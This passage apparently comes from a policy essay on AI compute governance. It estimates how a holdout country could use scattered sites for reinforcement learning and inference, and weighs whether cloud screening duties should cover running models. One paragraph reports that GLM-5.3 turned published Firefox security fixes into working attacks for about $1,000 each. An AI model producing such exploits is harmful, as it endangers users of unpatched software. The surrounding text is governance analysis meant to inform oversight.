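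That comparison dates from the beginning of reasoning training, and two things have changed since then, one of which is the amount of computing. Epoch AI reported tenfold growth every three to five months, which can't have lasted. Even at the slower of those rates, reasoning training would have gone from a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute in December 2024 to about 4,000 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute by November 2026, far more than the roughly 10^26 operations used to train a frontier model in July 2026. The leading American developers don't publish figures that would show when the growth slowed.

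Smaller projects disclose more about how they divide their computing between stages of training, and the proportions vary widely. Reinforcement learning took 84% of the chip-hours for the Cantonese models but only 1.4% for the Indic model, whose developers used most of their chip-hours for further pre-training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a run by Prime Intellect that used up to 512 H200s for a model with 106 billion parameters. DeepSeek had used the same number of H800s for a model six times as large.

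Developers also now start from better models. V3 had not been through R1's kind of training, so it had a lot to gain. Most of the best open-weight models have already been through it. When Prime Intellect applied more reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, it found large general improvements hard to get. A holdout that fine-tunes the best open-weight model of 2026 should therefore expect gains more like Thomson's than like the jump from GPT-4o to o1-high.

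### Why reinforcement learning can use scattered sites

In pre-training, chips process a batch of text and immediately use it to update the model. Reinforcement learning splits the work into steps that need different kinds of capacity:

1. Many copies of the model each write answers to a set of problems.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by checking a number or running the model's code.
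3. One group of chips uses the scored answers to update the model.
4. That group sends the new parameters to all the copies, and the next round begins.

The copies in step 1 don't need to communicate with each other. In reinforcement learning, a model may process text up to 1,000 times for each update, compared with once in pre-training (Kryś et al.). Sites that only generate answers need less memory than training sites and send back only text and scores.

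Measurements from the Cantonese project show that the split depends on how long the answers are. In its main stage of reinforcement learning, writing answers took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In an earlier stage, it took only 37% and 23%. A model that reasons at length therefore suits scattered sites better than one that gives short replies.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on volunteers' machines around the world. Anyone could contribute chips to generate answers, while Prime Intellect computed the updates on its own cluster. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new parameters to every machine took 14 minutes on average, and each training step took about 22 minutes. The cluster rarely had to wait, because it trained on answers the model had written two or more updates earlier. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model,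 training on answers up to four updates old did no harm.

Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates did. At that ratio, if country B used all 2,000 chips at one site for updates, about 9,000 chips elsewhere could supply the answers. The run would occupy between five and six of B's hundred sites. Over 90 days, it would use 33,000 accelerator-months, about 160 times what DeepSeek used for R1. To use more sites, B would have to spread the updates over several of them, using the low-communication methods that developers use for pre-training.

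The limit may loosen as models attempt harder problems. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded problems on which the model got every answer right or every answer wrong, because it can't learn from them, and had the model generate answers until they had enough useful ones. Harder problems would lead to more discarded answers, so they expect generating answers to take a larger share of the computing.

The INTELLECT-2 run shows that distant machines can supply the answers, but it doesn't show that the method produces a better model. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME and 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 76.6% and 66.3% for QwQ-32B, but it did slightly worse at following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and they say it is unclear whether distributing the work caused this.

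The connections are unlikely to be the obstacle for B. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open-weight models at about 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second internet line could deliver that to a site in about 13 minutes, roughly as long as Prime Intellect needed for a much smaller model.

### How many copies a site can run

Inference can be split up further, because copies of a model answering users' questions don't need to communicate with each other. Only the chips running the same copy need a fast connection, since each holds part of the model and they exchange results for every token. The number of copies a holdout can run therefore depends on its total capacity and hardly at all on how many sites its chips are spread across.

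The number of chips needed to run each copy of a model depends mainly on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 gigabytes when its 671 billion parameters are rounded to 4 bits each. The smallest practical setup is one machine with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes and costs about $350,000. The paper argues for a rival chip, so it may overstate the cost of Nvidia's, but the memory calculation is sound.

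A model that takes up 1 terabyte needs 13 H100s just to hold its parameters. In practice it would run on two eight-chip machines, whose combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory leave room for the text of users' conversations. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need three machines.

| Model | Parameters take up | H100s per copy | Copies on one of B's sites | Copies in all of B | Copies in A |
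|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits | 400 GB | 8 | 250 | 25,000 | 6,250 |
| Largest open-weight models, early 2026 | 1 TB | 16 | 125 | 12,500 | 3,125 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 24 | 83 | 8,300 | 2,080 |

A's single campus can compete with B's hundred sites for pre-training, but B can run four times as much inference, whatever the model, because it has four times as many chips.

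Each copy can serve many people at once. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 5% utilisation, the low end of what Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, eight H100s could generate about 5,400 tokens a second, enough for roughly 100 users at 50 tokens a second each. On the same assumptions, one of B's sites could serve about 27,000 people at once and the whole country 2.7 million. The real numbers would depend on the length of the conversations, since longer ones take up more memory.

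H100-equivalents are a less reliable unit here than for training because they count only a chip's speed, not its memory. An H200 is no faster than an H100 by this measure but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s can hold a 1-terabyte model that needs 16 H100s, though with little room to spare. A coalition could estimate inference capacity better by recording each country's chip types as well as its total.

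### Using a frontier model without training one

A country can run thousands of copies of a model only if it has the model's parameters. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters private and can decide which data centres hold them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a holdout can use one without any training capacity.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of three months in October 2025, so the lag had not shrunk. In computer security, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

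Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the difference matters less than it used to. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and office tasks as the closed models that companies pay for.

A count of computing capacity would miss these models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is about a ninth of the threshold for a near-frontier run and an 86th of Grok 4's total. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index and Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. A holdout that downloaded Kimi K2.5 therefore had a model about as capable as Grok 4, which came from the largest known training run, half a year after Grok 4's release. Even with Moonshot's data and methods, one of B's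 sites would need almost four months at 30% utilisation to do a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

The lag could grow again, because it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, choosing to publish their models. But a company can't take back a published model, since anyone may have copied it. If every developer stopped publishing today, holdouts would keep the models they had, and those models would fall further behind the frontier each month.

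### Whether inference needs the same duty

One reply is that running a model doesn't advance the frontier. If a coalition screens customers to learn who is training the most capable models, it learns little by screening a company that runs someone else's. The developer is already known, and if the model is open-weight, the coalition's own experts can test it. On this view, the coalition needs to act before the developer publishes the model, and requiring cloud operators to screen the customers who run it comes too late.

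Barnett partly agrees. He wants governments to keep the ability to stop dangerous training, but the regime he describes would allow people to run existing models, because he does not consider them dangerous enough to restrict. He concentrates on training because governments would find inference much harder to control. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it.

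The reply is weaker when models help make other models. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, which is inference, and developers also use models to create synthetic training data. Barnett worries more about a model that can do AI research by itself, because it could quickly improve training methods using only inference. The number of copies of such a model that a holdout can run would matter at least as much as the size of its largest campus.

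Running a model can also do harm directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. At $2 per H100-hour, $1,000 rents an eight-chip machine for less than three days, so a customer of that size would fall below any training threshold.

A gap for inference therefore exists, but the screening duty would be hard to extend to it. Two eight-chip machines cost about $23,000 a month to rent, which many ordinary businesses can afford. If operators had to report every customer that could run one copy of a large model, governments would receive too many reports, the same problem that led Egan and Heim to reject a low threshold for training.

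Barnett mentions two alternatives that look at what customers do. In a world with dangerous models, operators could watch for particular kinds of forbidden work or check that their chips run only approved models. Both are more intrusive than Egan and Heim's scheme, which requires only the operator's invoices. A milder rule would require operators to record who their customers are and report them only after evidence of misuse.

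Rules based on computing capacity can still cover large-scale inference. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model for large numbers of people takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters, that cost more than most groups can afford. Someone using one copy to find a weakness in a browser will escape any rule based on capacity, but a company running a thousand copies of a 1-terabyte model needs 16,000 H100s. That is more than twice the 7,000 that could do a near-frontier training run in nine months, so a duty aimed at training would cover the company too.

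Training, fine-tuning and inference each need a different kind of capacity, so a coalition would have to measure its gap differently for each. The amounts below assume 30% utilisation for pre-training.

| Activity | What it needs | Measure that fits | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at the size of Grok 4's run | Tens of thousands of chips that can work on one model | Largest campus, plus any sites that the same owner has joined by fibre | About 70,000 H100-equivalents for nine months |
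| Near-frontier pre-training | Thousands of chips on one site or a handful | Accelerator-months that one customer can obtain within nine months | About 63,000, plus the penalty for several sites |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | One cluster that can hold the model and its gradients | Accelerator-months that one customer can obtain | 3 to 275 in the published cases |
| Reinforcement learning on a large scale | One site for updates and any number for writing answers | Accelerator-months across all of a customer's sites, with its largest site as the limit on updates | About 33,000 in 90 days on five or six of B's sites |
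| Running a model | A few chips close together for each copy | Total capacity, with the memory of each type of chip | 8 to 24 H100s per copy |
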